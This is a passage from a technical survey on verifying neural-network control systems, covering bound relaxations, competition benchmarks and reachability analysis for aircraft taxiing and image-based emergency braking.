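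**Products of latents and features.** Akinwande and colleagues' generator contains such products by design. FiLM, the operation through which the sun's altitude enters, multiplies each feature h by a factor that depends on the latent. For their colour images, this means 8,192 products in the last feature layer and 3,072 in the image. They bound each one with the McCormick relaxation. For a product xy, with x between x_L and x_U and y between y_L and y_U, it gives two lower and two upper bounds:

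xy ≥ x_L y + y_L x − x_L y_L

xy ≥ x_U y + y_U x − x_U y_U

xy ≤ x_U y + y_L x − x_U y_L

xy ≤ x_L y + y_U x − x_L y_U.

Expanding (x − x_L)(y − y_L) ≥ 0 gives the first inequality, and the others follow similarly. The right-hand sides are linear in x and y, so the verifier can continue with linear bounds.

The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two widths. If the latent's factor varies by 1 over the whole range of sun altitudes and the feature varies by 0.2 within a cell, the bounds are off by at most 0.05. Halving the feature's range halves the error, even if the sun's altitude still covers its full range. Smaller cells therefore tighten the bounds for this layer, unlike in the two-pixel example with intervals. They don't remove the looseness in later layers, where a wide range of brightness still makes the input ranges of ReLUs include zero and those of tanh cover more of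 its bend.

**Normalization.** Many networks rescale their features to a standard range. After training, batch normalization uses a fixed scale and shift for each channel, so a verifier can handle it exactly. Layer and group normalization instead compute a mean and standard deviation from the current input and divide by the standard deviation.

An example with two features, a and b, shows the difficulty. Suppose a lies between 2 and 3 and b between 0 and 1. Layer normalization subtracts their average from a, which gives (a − b)/2, and divides by their standard deviation, which is also (a − b)/2 because a is larger. The result is always 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for each, and therefore 0.33 to 3 for the quotient. If the features can be nearly equal, the lower bound on the standard deviation approaches zero and the upper bound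 on the quotient becomes very large. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by using batch normalization throughout their generator.

**Attention.** An attention layer combines all of these difficulties. It multiplies pairs of features to get a score for each position in the image, turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, and multiplies the weights by a third set of features. Suppose there are two positions whose scores are always equal but can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both weights are then always 0.5, but bounding the scores separately allows each weight to be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Treating the weights as independent in the next layer then allows their sum to reach 1.46, although the true sum is always 1.

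To measure the computational burden, Akinwande and colleagues attached three perception networks to the same colour braking generator and gave each about ten hours on an H100.

| Perception network | Weights | Cells proved | Minutes per proved cell | Distance error on test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 4.9 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 10.8 | 0.383 m |
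| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 | 0.166 m |

The first two networks have similar sizes and the same accuracy, so attention itself seems to account for a little more than a factor of two here. The drop from 55 cells to 10 is harder to interpret because the original network has 15 times as many weights as the small one, and there is no convolutional network of that size to compare it with. The analysis started with the cells that had the most clearance, so the ten cells completed for the original network should be among the easiest, and its average time would probably rise on the rest.

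The network that is hardest to verify makes less than half the distance error of the other two. Akinwande and colleagues used the convolutional network for their main colour result, so that result applies to a less accurate controller than the one in the original benchmark. Cai and colleagues analyzed a system with attention in both the generator and the controller, but with fewer control decisions per second. Akinwande and colleagues report that this analysis took roughly 3,600 GPU-hours, compared with 374 for the grayscale system.

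The 2026 competition also has a benchmark for attention, made of two small vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) with two or three layers each. Tools must prove that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 never alters the classification. To make this feasible, the designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123 of 200 cases. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely reveal a wrongly reported proof.

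### Image generators in the verification competition

The competition also includes the braking-image problems that Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak submitted in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes these problems as testing whether the discriminator's distance estimate matches the distance requested from the generator over a small range of inputs.

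The 2026 edition has 21 of these problems. The eight networks have between 500,000 and 68 million weights, and the images are 32 or 64 pixels on each side. Some of the networks are convolutional and others are vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the tools that solved at least one problem and received no penalty for a wrong answer:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved, out of 21 |
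| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A tool can find a counterexample by searching for a single bad input, while a proof needs tight bounds over the whole range. NNV found 11 counterexamples, but neither it nor nnenum proved anything, although both solved every LinearizeNN problem. Moving from the small taxiing network to a convolutional or transformer generator was therefore enough to prevent two well-known tools based on star sets from proving any property.

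The best tools can now solve most of the benchmark's problems. One of them, Vibecheck, is mostly the product of AI. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But each benchmark problem covers only a small range of distances and latents, and a tool has about 17 minutes per problem on average. Solving 20 of 21 problems shows that verifiers can bound these generators locally, which is much easier than covering every distance under a wide range of conditions.

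In each of the 12 counterexamples, some distance and latent setting within the allowed range produces an image whose estimated distance falls outside the permitted margin. Either the generator rendered the car at the wrong distance or the discriminator misestimated the distance in a correct image, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. The proposers chose the margins, so 12 out of 21 is not a failure rate for generators in general. The counterexamples do show that a small box of inputs can contain images that the generator's own discriminator places at the wrong distance.

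## Following the closed loop over many steps

Once a verifier has bounded the steering angle in a cell, the dynamics turn those bounds into a range of next states. This is easy for taxiing, because a larger heading error always gives a larger next position and a larger steering angle always gives a larger next heading. Katz and colleagues therefore insert the lowest values to get the lowest next state and the highest values to get the highest:

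p′ lies between p_min + v Δt sin θ_min and p_max + v Δt sin θ_max

θ′ lies between θ_min + (v/L) Δt tan φ_min and θ_max + (v/L) Δt tan φ_max.

This covers 0.05 s, so 20 repetitions give the range of states at the next image, a second later.

For the cell with positions from 4.98 to 5.16 m and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, the steering rule gives angles between −4.02 and −3.69 degrees if the perception network reads every image correctly. After one second, the position lies between 4.82 and 5.04 m and the heading between −4.03 and −3.22 degrees. This box overlaps six grid cells, which are the original cell's successors. In the real benchmark, the latents and the network's reading errors widen the steering range. When Cai and colleagues applied the same method to one cell, they got 18 successors.

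### Two recursions on the grid

Write N(c) for the successor cells of a cell c. To find the cells from which the aircraft might leave the runway, Katz and colleagues work backwards from the edge:

B₀ = all cells that touch the unsafe region

B_{k+1} = B_k together with every cell c for which N(c) contains a cell of B_k.

The set grows until a round adds no new cells, which must happen eventually because the grid is finite. The surrogate system can never reach an unsafe state if it starts in a cell outside the final set. The analysis is inconclusive for the cells that the recursion added.

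A second recursion works forwards from a region of starting states:

R₀ = all cells that overlap the starting region

R_{t+1} = all cells in N(c), for any c in R_t.

Katz and colleagues state this rule in terms of the destination cell, which is reachable at time t + 1 if the aircraft could have come from at least one cell reachable at time t. They confusingly call those earlier cells "succ" in their formula.

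The next set depends only on the current one, so if R_{t+1} equals R_t, the set never changes again. The surrogate system cannot leave this invariant set, so a finite calculation can give a guarantee that holds for all later steps.

Katz and colleagues found that, for an aircraft that starts within 10 m of the centreline with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks to an invariant region near the centreline in 16 seconds. That is about as fast as the dynamics allow. Under the steering rule with perfect readings, an aircraft that starts 10 m out and points 10 degrees outward is still roughly 0.3 m (about two cells) from the centreline after 16 seconds.

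This result shows that the controller steers the aircraft to the middle, but not that the aircraft stays on the runway on the way there. The aircraft in that example first runs about 0.4 m over the edge and then comes back. The backward recursion checks whether the aircraft stays on the runway, but it is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outward. Some of those cells are unsafe, and others may be safe cells that the analysis was too loose to prove safe.

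### Two sources of looseness

Cai and colleagues trace the looseness to two operations, and they call the results one-step error and multi-step error.

The formulas for the next state give a box that is too large, because they combine the highest heading in the cell with the highest steering angle, although no single state produces both. In the example cell, the controller turns an aircraft with a heading of 0.47 degrees more sharply than one at the same position with a heading of 0, but the formulas pair the largest heading with the weakest correction. After one second, the true headings range from −3.82 to −3.43 degrees, less than half the width of the computed range. The true set of next states is a thin slanted parallelogram with about a quarter of the box's area, and it touches four cells instead of six.

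**Multi-step error.** After each step, the method replaces the computed box with all the cells it overlaps. If the box reaches a millimetre into a cell, the next step starts from the whole cell. A loop with one variable shows how this adds up. Let

x′ = ax, with a between 0 and 1,

so that every state moves towards 0. If the analysis rounds outward to cells of width w after every step, the largest |x| in the computed set can settle as high as w/(1 − a), although the true set shrinks to a point. Rounding only after every m steps lowers this limit to

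w/(1 − aᵐ).

With a = 0.9, the limit is 10 cells for m = 1, 5.3 cells for m = 2 and 3.7 cells for m = 3. If a controller corrects errors slowly, a is close to 1 and the limit is much higher. Running the same controller more often has a similar effect, because each step corrects less of the error. In this example, doubling the control rate raises a to 0.949 and raises the limit for m = 1 from 10 cells to about 19.

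The taxiing loop tolerates rounding fairly well. Each step lasts one second, long enough for the set of states covered by a cell to lose about 40% of its area when readings are perfect. The computed set grows only if rounding adds back more area than this.

### Composition and unrolling

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues join the dynamics to the generator and controller and bound the next state directly. They tried two versions of this method, which they call composition.

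The simpler way is to add the dynamics to the network as one more layer and run a verifier on the combined network. This failed for taxiing. The verifier α,β-CROWN starts with rough bounds and then refines them. Its first bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite, so the refinement had no finite starting point.

The other way uses exact star sets from the verifier nnenum, which record how the steering angle depends on the position and heading within the cell. The taxiing dynamics are nonlinear, so Cai and colleagues approximate them linearly around the middle of each star set and add a margin that covers the largest error. The margin is tiny compared with the cell height of 0.47 degrees. If the steering angle is within 1 degree of 10 degrees, the nonlinearity adds about 0.003 degrees to the heading over a second.

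Unrolling the closed loop is meant to reduce multi-step error. A two-step network contains two copies of the generator, controller and dynamics in sequence, and the next state from the first copy is the input to the second. The analysis computes the states reachable from a cell in two steps and rounds to the grid only after the second step.

Each copy needs its own latents because the lighting and markings may differ between images. A second step raises the number of inputs from four to six for taxiing and from six to ten for braking. A third step raises the braking count to 14.

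A two-step analysis also has to account for the states it jumps over, because an aircraft could be safe after two steps and after four but off the runway after three. When the forward algorithm of Cai and colleagues jumps m steps at a time, it therefore also computes the sets reached after 1 to m − 1 steps from each starting set, and checks them all for unsafe states.

The backward algorithm first marks every cell that could reach an unsafe state in fewer than m steps. It then repeatedly adds the cells that could reach a marked cell in exactly m steps. Suppose m = 3 and a run crashes at step 7. At step 6, the run is in a cell that could reach an unsafe state in one step, so the algorithm marks that cell at the start. It then adds the run's cell at step 3, and after that the cell where the run began.

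### What the improvements gain in taxiing

Cai and colleagues compared three methods on the taxiing grid: their version of the 2021 method as a baseline, a one-step method that adds composition, and a two-step method that adds both composition and unrolling. The second column gives results for a single starting cell, and the third and fourth give results for the full starting region within 10 m and 10 degrees.

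| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Time until convergence | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not reported |
| One-step | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Two-step | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

The baseline's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's but still covers only 4% of the grid. All three methods show that the controller guides the aircraft to the middle, so on the original benchmark the improvements make an already successful proof more precise.

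On harder problems, the one-step and two-step methods can verify safety when the baseline cannot. In one variant, Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, leaving a quarter as many to analyse. For starts within 9 m and 10 degrees, the baseline and one-step methods could not rule out the aircraft leaving the runway after 3 seconds, but the two-step method proved that it stays on. In another variant, they trained the controller for less time, so it returned the aircraft to the centreline more slowly. The baseline failed after 15 seconds, but the one-step and two-step methods both succeeded.

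Adding the second step multiplies the computing time by about 77, from about 11 seconds for an average cell to more than 14 minutes. Exact star sets are probably the reason, since every case that comes out of the first copy of the network can split again in the second. The ratio is approximate because it compares single-machine totals combined from runs on several computers.

The convergence times differ from the original result. Cai and colleagues report 22 seconds for the baseline, while Katz and colleagues reported 16. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) gives 20 seconds for both the 2021 method and its own version of it. The times may differ because the set must stop changing completely to converge, so slightly different bounds on a few border cells could delay convergence by several seconds. The two-step method may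 take longest because its set has further to shrink. The disagreement doesn't affect safety much, because the guarantee depends on the final set and not on when the analysis reaches it.

### Why the one-step method proves nothing about braking

Exact star sets were not feasible for braking. Because the braking dynamics are linear, Cai and colleagues could add them to the network as a layer and use α,β-CROWN instead.

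They also saved time by not computing the tightest possible bounds, since the result has to be rounded to grid cells anyway. They first simulated the system to see which cells it reaches, then used the verifier to try to prove that it reaches no others. Whenever the proof failed, they widened the range by a cell.

The evaluation began with 5,000 simulations from each of the 10,000 cells. In 3,463 cells, at least one simulated car hit the obstacle, which leaves 6,537 cells that might be safe. At the benchmark's normal rate of 20 images a second, the one-step method proved none of them safe. The result was inconclusive even for a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at walking pace or slower.

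The cause is the size of the cells. The cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed spans 59.4 to 60 m and 0 to 0.3 m/s. In one 0.05 s step, a car at 0.3 m/s moves 0.015 m, or 1/40 of the cell's width. A car that starts at 59.4 m therefore just enters the neighbouring cell, and the analysis has to include all of that cell, down to 58.8 m.

The same rounding cancels the car's deceleration. Without a braking command, the car loses 0.13 m/s per step, so its speed falls from 0.3 to 0.17 m/s. But 0.17 m/s is still in the lowest row of the grid, so the next step starts again from 0.3 m/s. After 100 steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle. A real car would stop within three steps and travel less than 3 cm.

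Only a large loss of speed prevents this. The fastest car in a cell is certain to leave its row only if it loses at least 0.3 m/s before the analysis rounds again. The table shows how hard it must brake to do that, using the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model. It also lists the number of cells that Cai and colleagues proved at 20 images a second.

| Steps between roundings | Deceleration needed | Braking command needed (0 to 1) | Cells proved safe |
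| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 m/s² | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 m/s² | 0.09 | 384 |
| 3 | 2.0 m/s² | none | 2,669 |

With one step between roundings, a car in the lowest row counts as stopping only if the verifier can guarantee a braking command of at least 0.64. Since no cell in that row was proved safe, the guaranteed command must stay below 0.64 at every distance. No faster car can be proved safe either. Full braking removes 0.40 m/s per step, less than the height of two rows, so the computed set always passes through the lowest row before the car stops, and from there it continues to the obstacle.

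With three steps between roundings, every car loses at least 0.38 m/s even if it never brakes, so the set always moves down by at least one row. This probably explains much of the increase from 384 to 2,669 cells.

Three steps still leave 3,868 cells inconclusive, because the rounding makes the car appear to brake less and travel further than it does. A car braking fully from 20.1 m/s loses 1.19 m/s in three steps, but after rounding the analysis counts only 0.9 m/s. It also rounds the distance down to the edge of a cell each time, which can remove up to 0.6 m. The car stops in about 26 m, but the analysis can only prove that it stops within about 41 m. A perfect verifier would not close this gap, because the calculation already assumes that the braking command is known exactly.

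Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps because the unrolled network became too slow to analyse. Smaller cells would also reduce the rounding, but making them a tenth as large in each direction would raise their number from 10,000 to a million. They also warn that the time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Later work kept the grid but changed the analysis, and decided every cell.

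### Slower controllers are easier to verify

If rounding too often causes the trouble, another remedy is to run the controller less often. Cai and colleagues tried 10 and 5 images a second. The slower controller brakes slightly less well, and the number of cells with a simulated crash rises from 3,463 at the original rate to 3,521 at 10 images a second and 3,617 at 5. But the share of inconclusive cells with the three-step method falls from 38.7% to 7.4% and then to 3.5%.

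Arranging all their results for the convolutional controller by the time between roundings shows a simple pattern. (A table in their appendix has the labels for 5 and 20 images a second the wrong way round. The figures here follow the main text.)

| Time between roundings | Images per second × steps | Cells proved safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 20 × 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 × 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 × 1 | 390 |
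| 0.15 s | 20 × 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 × 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 × 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 × 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 × 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 × 3 | 6,035 |

The analysis proves almost the same number of cells for two settings with the same time between roundings, whether the extra time comes from unrolling or from a slower controller. Similarly, in the full-braking example, if the time step lengthens with the control period, the clearance that the three-step analysis needs from a starting speed of 20.1 m/s falls from 41 m to about 33 m at 10 images a second and about 31 m at five, even though the car's stopping distance grows by a metre or two.

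The choice of network also makes little difference. At 10 images a second, the version with attention layers and colour images gives 390, 2,890 and 5,707 proved cells for one, two and three steps, while the convolutional version gives 390, 2,892 and 5,739. The two systems have different generators, controllers and image types, so the close match suggests that the grid and the dynamics determine whether most cells can be proved, and that the precision of the network bounds matters for only a few. The match is also evidence that the verifier's loose bounds on attention layers are not the main obstacle.

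The networks do affect the computing time:

| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 125 hours | 169 hours | 374 hours |
| With attention | 2,631 hours | 3,113 hours | 3,609 hours |

These times grow far more slowly with the number of steps than the taxiing times, because linear bounds do not split into cases. Cai and colleagues report the 125 and 374 hours for 10 images a second, whereas *Closing the Loop* reports 374 hours for 20 images a second. The times at the two rates may well be similar, since the unrolled networks are the same size.

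A proof for the slower controller does not apply to the faster one, because they are different systems, so it is useful only if the car runs at the lower rate. The lower rate might be worthwhile for this benchmark, where going from 20 to 10 images a second adds 58 cells with a known crash and gains proofs for 3,070 cells. But the benchmark has only a stationary obstacle, and the lower rate could be a bad choice for a vehicle that has to react quickly to something unexpected.

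### Steering without a control period

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same effect in taxiing. They varied how often the controller updates the steering angle and measured how much of the state space they could show to be safe:

| Steering updates per second | Verifiable share |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

At 100 updates a second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves sideways 9 mm per step, about a twentieth of a cell. Rounding then outweighs the controller's corrections, as it does in braking.

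The last row comes from a different method, which assumes that the controller adjusts the steering continuously in response to the state. The dynamics then become differential equations. With no control period, the analyst can choose how much time passes between roundings. However, tools for differential equations can't handle these equations if they contain a large neural network.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore replace the joined network in each cell with a linear formula plus an uncertainty:

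φ = A s + b + u, with u between u_min and u_max.

Linear regression gives A and b, while u_min and u_max come from the smallest and largest differences between the network and the formula. CORA, a standard tool for differential equations, then computes the successor cells.

The formula has to hold everywhere the aircraft might go before the next rounding, not just inside the starting cell. Where it might go isn't known until the analysis has run, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues first estimate it by simulating the aircraft from sampled states in the cell and drawing a region around the start and end points. They enlarge this region somewhat and fit the formula there. If the reachable set computed with that formula leaves the region, they enlarge the region and try again.

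This calculation is a proof only if the network's output stays within the uncertainty around the formula. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to verify this with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but the result was inconclusive for about 80% of the cells, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours. Most of the remaining cells passed, but in a few the network's output exceeded the allowed range by about 5%. Widening every range by 10% reduced the verifiable share only from 84% to 83%. So the result is not very sensitive to errors of that size, but for most cells nobody had shown that the errors are that small.

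The check was hard partly because it compares the output with a formula that depends on the input, while the tools were designed to check fixed limits on the output. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore had to add a connection that carries the input around the network to its output. Verifiers have improved since then, and several can now solve all the LinearizeNN problems, which involve the same kind of check on the same taxiing network. Repeating the check for all 16,384 cells might now be feasible and would show whether the 83% holds.

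Even a complete check would not account for the slightly irregular intervals at which a real camera and computer deliver steering commands. An actual aircraft therefore matches neither the fixed-rate model nor the continuous one. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave controllers with varying rates to future work.

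## Deciding the cells that remain inconclusive

A cell can stay inconclusive for two reasons. Geng and colleagues call a cell mixed if it contains both safe and unsafe states. They call it loose if its states are all safe, or all unsafe, but the computed bounds are too wide to show it. Tighter bounds can settle a loose cell but not a mixed one, because any set that contains all the runs from a mixed cell also contains a crash. The only remedy is to split the mixed cell near the boundary between safe and unsafe states and analyse the pieces separately.

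Few cells on the braking grid can be mixed. A faster car needs more room to stop, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states should climb steadily from one corner of the grid, and such a curve crosses at most 199 of the 10,000 cells. The earlier analysis by Cai and colleagues set aside every cell with a simulated crash, then proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 inconclusive. Nearly all of the inconclusive cells therefore had to be loose. The procedure that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026 confirms this for the same surrogate system, showing that 3,867 of those cells are safe throughout and one contains a crash.

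### From sampling to unrolling

The procedure starts by looking for crashes. For each cell, it simulates 5,000 runs from random starting states with random latents, then adds five rounds of more targeted sampling. If a run reaches the obstacle, the procedure recomputes it in higher-precision arithmetic and labels the cell "falsified" if the crash is confirmed. Sampling takes little compute, and doing it first avoids running the more compute-intensive analyses on cells that they could never prove safe.

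A single crash is enough to falsify a cell, even though other states in it may be safe. For example, in the cell from 21.0 to 21.6 m and 18.0 to 18.3 m/s, a car that starts at 21.6 m and 18.0 m/s stops with about 0.7 m to spare at full braking. With the same braking, a car that starts at 21.0 m and 18.3 m/s needs almost 21.6 m and hits the obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues mark the whole cell unsafe, so the region they report as safe leaves out some safe states but should contain no unsafe ones. If the boundary cuts about 200 cells roughly in half, the safe states left out make up around 1% of the grid. Geng and colleagues use a stricter label, "violating", which requires every state in the cell to fail, so counts of falsified and violating cells aren't comparable.

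For each remaining cell, forward analysis computes a box around the possible states at every step. The cell is safe if the upper limit on speed reaches zero while the lower limit on distance is still positive. The analysis runs for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 s, which is just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to stop without any braking command.

The procedure uses the grid only to define the starting cells and never rounds a set outward to whole cells. That rounding kept Cai and colleagues' one-step method from proving any braking cell safe. Without it, the procedure can prove the slowest, most distant cell safe in three steps.

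If the box touches the obstacle, the procedure tunes the slopes of its linear bounds. It can also divide the cell into a 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid and analyse each piece, and it used a 12 × 12 grid for three difficult cells. A divided cell counts as safe only if every piece does.

Verifiers can also split on a ReLU inside the network, assuming that its input is positive in one case and negative in the other. The ReLU is then exactly linear in each case. *Closing the Loop* notes that such a split may not tighten the bounds by itself, because linear bounds treat each unit separately and ignore the new assumption. Verifiers therefore add the assumption to the calculation with a multiplier, which they tune along with the slopes. Akinwande and colleagues used this kind of splitting for the colour system but not for the grayscale one.

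The next step is symbolic analysis, the unrolling that Cai and colleagues also used. It decided only three cells on the grayscale system, even with a time limit of up to an hour, and none on the colour system. Akinwande and colleagues say they don't yet know why it decided so few. One likely reason is that unrolling helped Cai and colleagues mainly by reducing how often they rounded to the grid, and the new procedure doesn't round at all.

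### Working back from the obstacle

Backward analysis bounds the set of states from which the system could reach the unsafe region, and it sometimes works better than following the system forward. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. In forward analysis, a single box that contains both routes also covers the obstacle between them, so the proof fails. The states that actually lead into the obstacle may be far from the starting region.

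A neural network is hard to run in reverse because a ReLU that outputs zero could have had any negative input, and the weight matrices often have no inverse. Rober and colleagues avoid this problem by first ignoring the controller and finding all states from which some permitted command would lead to the unsafe set. They then bound the controller's output over that region with ordinary forward tools, and keep only the states from which some command within those bounds would still lead to the unsafe set.

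Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, repeat this kind of calculation, using each result as the region for the next round. A smaller region gives tighter bounds, which can shrink the region again. They then join the two directions by dividing a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. The system avoids the unsafe set if

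- no forward set up to step F touches the unsafe set, and
- the forward set at step F contains no state that could reach the unsafe set within B more steps.

In the braking example, suppose forward analysis shows that after some number of steps the car is at least 5 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 4 m/s. Even without a braking command, the car slows by 2.53 m/s every second and stops within 3.3 m. The proof can therefore end at that step, without tracking the images and braking commands until the car stops. This helps because forward bounds tend to loosen as the set of states grows.

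### Results on the two braking grids

The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells each analysis decided.

| | Grayscale | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsified by sampling | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward bounds | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic unrolling | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| **Total verified** | **6,536** | **4,677** |
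| **Still open** | **0** | **1,825** |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure decides every cell on the grayscale grid, but the difficult cells account for most of the 1,043 GPU-hours. The first 80% of the grid took about 160 hours, or a little over a minute per cell, and the last 20% took about 880 hours, or 26 minutes per cell. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than 10 hours.

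On the grayscale images, backward analysis seems to have verified mostly cells where the camera makes no difference, so its apparent lead over the other methods is doubtful. It decided 3,774 cells, and the equations of motion alone show that in 3,776 cells the car always stops in time without a braking command. Forward bounds could settle those cells too, as long as they use the fact that a braking command is never negative. The grayscale count is therefore weak evidence that backward analysis can prove things that forward analysis can't. The colour count of 4,216 is somewhat stronger evidence, since at least 440 of those cells are safe only if the car brakes.

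By the same arithmetic, about 3,300 cells contain at least one starting state that leads to a crash even at full braking. Another 3,776 need no braking. In the remaining 2,900 or so, the outcome depends on how the controller responds to the images. On the grayscale grid, Akinwande and colleagues proved about 2,760 of these safe and found crashes in about 150. This is a strong result for the surrogate system, in which the controller does nearly as well as the physics allows.

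The colour result is less complete than its headline figure of over 80% resolved suggests. If all the cells that need no braking are among those already verified, only about 900 of the 2,900 cells that test the controller have proofs. Another 185 or so have known crashes, and 1,825 are open, all but three of them because Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed them. They estimate that finishing the grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, assuming the remaining cells are harder than the rest by as much as they were on the grayscale grid.

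The result is also for a modified system, which uses Akinwande and colleagues' own generator and replaces the attention-based perception network with a convolutional one. The original colour system at 20 images a second therefore remains unverified.

Both sets of proofs have a small numerical gap. The software computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds account for every rounding error. They do the final comparisons with zero in 64-bit arithmetic and record differences between the two precisions, which should catch large errors but does not prove that the bounds hold.

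### Choosing where to cut

Dividing a cell evenly is simple but wasteful, because splitting along some variables may do little to tighten the bounds. Geng and colleagues instead choose one variable at a time to split, using one rule for mixed cells and another for loose cells.

The method first simulates 1,000 runs of the surrogate system from random starting states and records the margin by which each run meets or misses its requirement. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between samples and estimates its own uncertainty, then predicts the margin elsewhere. If the predicted margin changes sign within an inconclusive cell, the method treats the cell as mixed and cuts it along the variable with which the margin varies most. The predictions also determine which cells to analyse first. A wrong prediction can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because a verifier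 still has to bound each piece.

The method treats every other inconclusive cell as loose. The predicted margin doesn't help here, since the trouble lies in the bounds. In large cells, most of the looseness comes from the images and the actions computed from them, so Geng and colleagues look for the cut that best separates the controller's actions. For each state variable i, they imagine cutting the cell in half, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and compute

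S_i = Σ_t |C(G(s_t)) − C(G(s′_t))|,

where s_t and s′_t are the states of the two runs at step t. They cut the variable with the largest S_i. This is called action-guided splitting.

The sum covers the whole run because some variables don't appear in the current image. In CartPole, the camera shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity. Suppose two carts start in the same place, one moving left and the other right, both at 0.2 m/s. Their first images are identical, so the controller takes the same action and a comparison of that step alone gives zero. After 20 steps, or 0.4 s, the carts are about 0.16 m apart if the controller pushes both equally. This is more than a quarter of the 0.6 m range of starting positions, and the images differ clearly.

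The task requires the pole to stay upright, and cart velocity has little effect on that. A rule based only on the predicted margin therefore makes 6% of its splits along cart velocity, compared with 34% for action-guided splitting.

The table compares rules for choosing the cut, all using the same verifier and method of ordering cells. It shows the percentage of the starting region still undecided after 400 seconds of computing for two state variables and 800 seconds for four.

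| Variable to cut | MountainCar (2 variables) | Pendulum (2) | CartPole (4) | Braking (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 1.01 | 20.44 | 21.88 | 80.55 |
| The widest | 1.01 | 12.64 | 17.94 | 76.39 |
| Largest effect on predicted margin | 1.01 | 4.29 | 63.36 | 60.96 |
| Largest effect on current action | 1.01 | 7.85 | 86.11 | 83.25 |
| Action-guided | 1.01 | 4.31 | 8.18 | 55.55 |

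Action-guided splitting makes the biggest difference on CartPole, where it leaves 8.18% undecided, compared with 21.88% when every cut bisects all four variables. The rule based on the current action does worst there because it never cuts the cart's velocity. With two variables, action-guided splitting is not clearly better than the best simpler rule. On MountainCar, every rule leaves about 1% undecided, probably because most of the remainder is mixed cells already at the minimum size. With 256 intervals per variable, a steadily rising boundary can cross cells covering up to 0.8% of the region.

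The four-dimensional braking task is much harder. Its two extra variables, brake strength and deceleration without braking, affect later images only by changing how far the car travels. Action-guided splitting makes 53% of its cuts along these two variables and still leaves 55.55% of the region undecided.

Mixed cells can explain only a small part of the undecided region. At the minimum cell size of 1/64 of each variable's range, a steadily rising boundary in four dimensions can cross cells covering up to about 6% of the full starting region. The task has two such boundaries, because the car can fail by hitting the obstacle or by stopping more than 3.5 m away. Most of the undecided region must therefore be loose or not yet analyzed. The full starting region is also small. The car starts 6 to 8 m from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, which covers the area of only four or five distance-speed cells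 in the larger braking grid.

### What more state variables cost

A uniform grid with 100 intervals per state variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and 100 million for four. The grayscale braking grid averaged about six minutes per cell. At that rate, a four-variable grid would need about 10 million GPU-hours, or nearly 1,200 years on a single GPU. Splitting difficult cells adds to this, because dividing each variable into six parts produces 36 pieces per cell with two variables and 1,296 with four.

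Adaptive splitting avoids much of this work if only a few variables matter in each part of the state space. Cutting CartPole's whole starting region into minimum-size pieces would produce nearly 17 million of them, but action-guided splitting decided almost 92% of the region with about 11,800 verifier calls. Adaptive splitting helps less when every variable affects the bounds, because halving all four variables one after another produces the same 16 pieces as halving them all at once.

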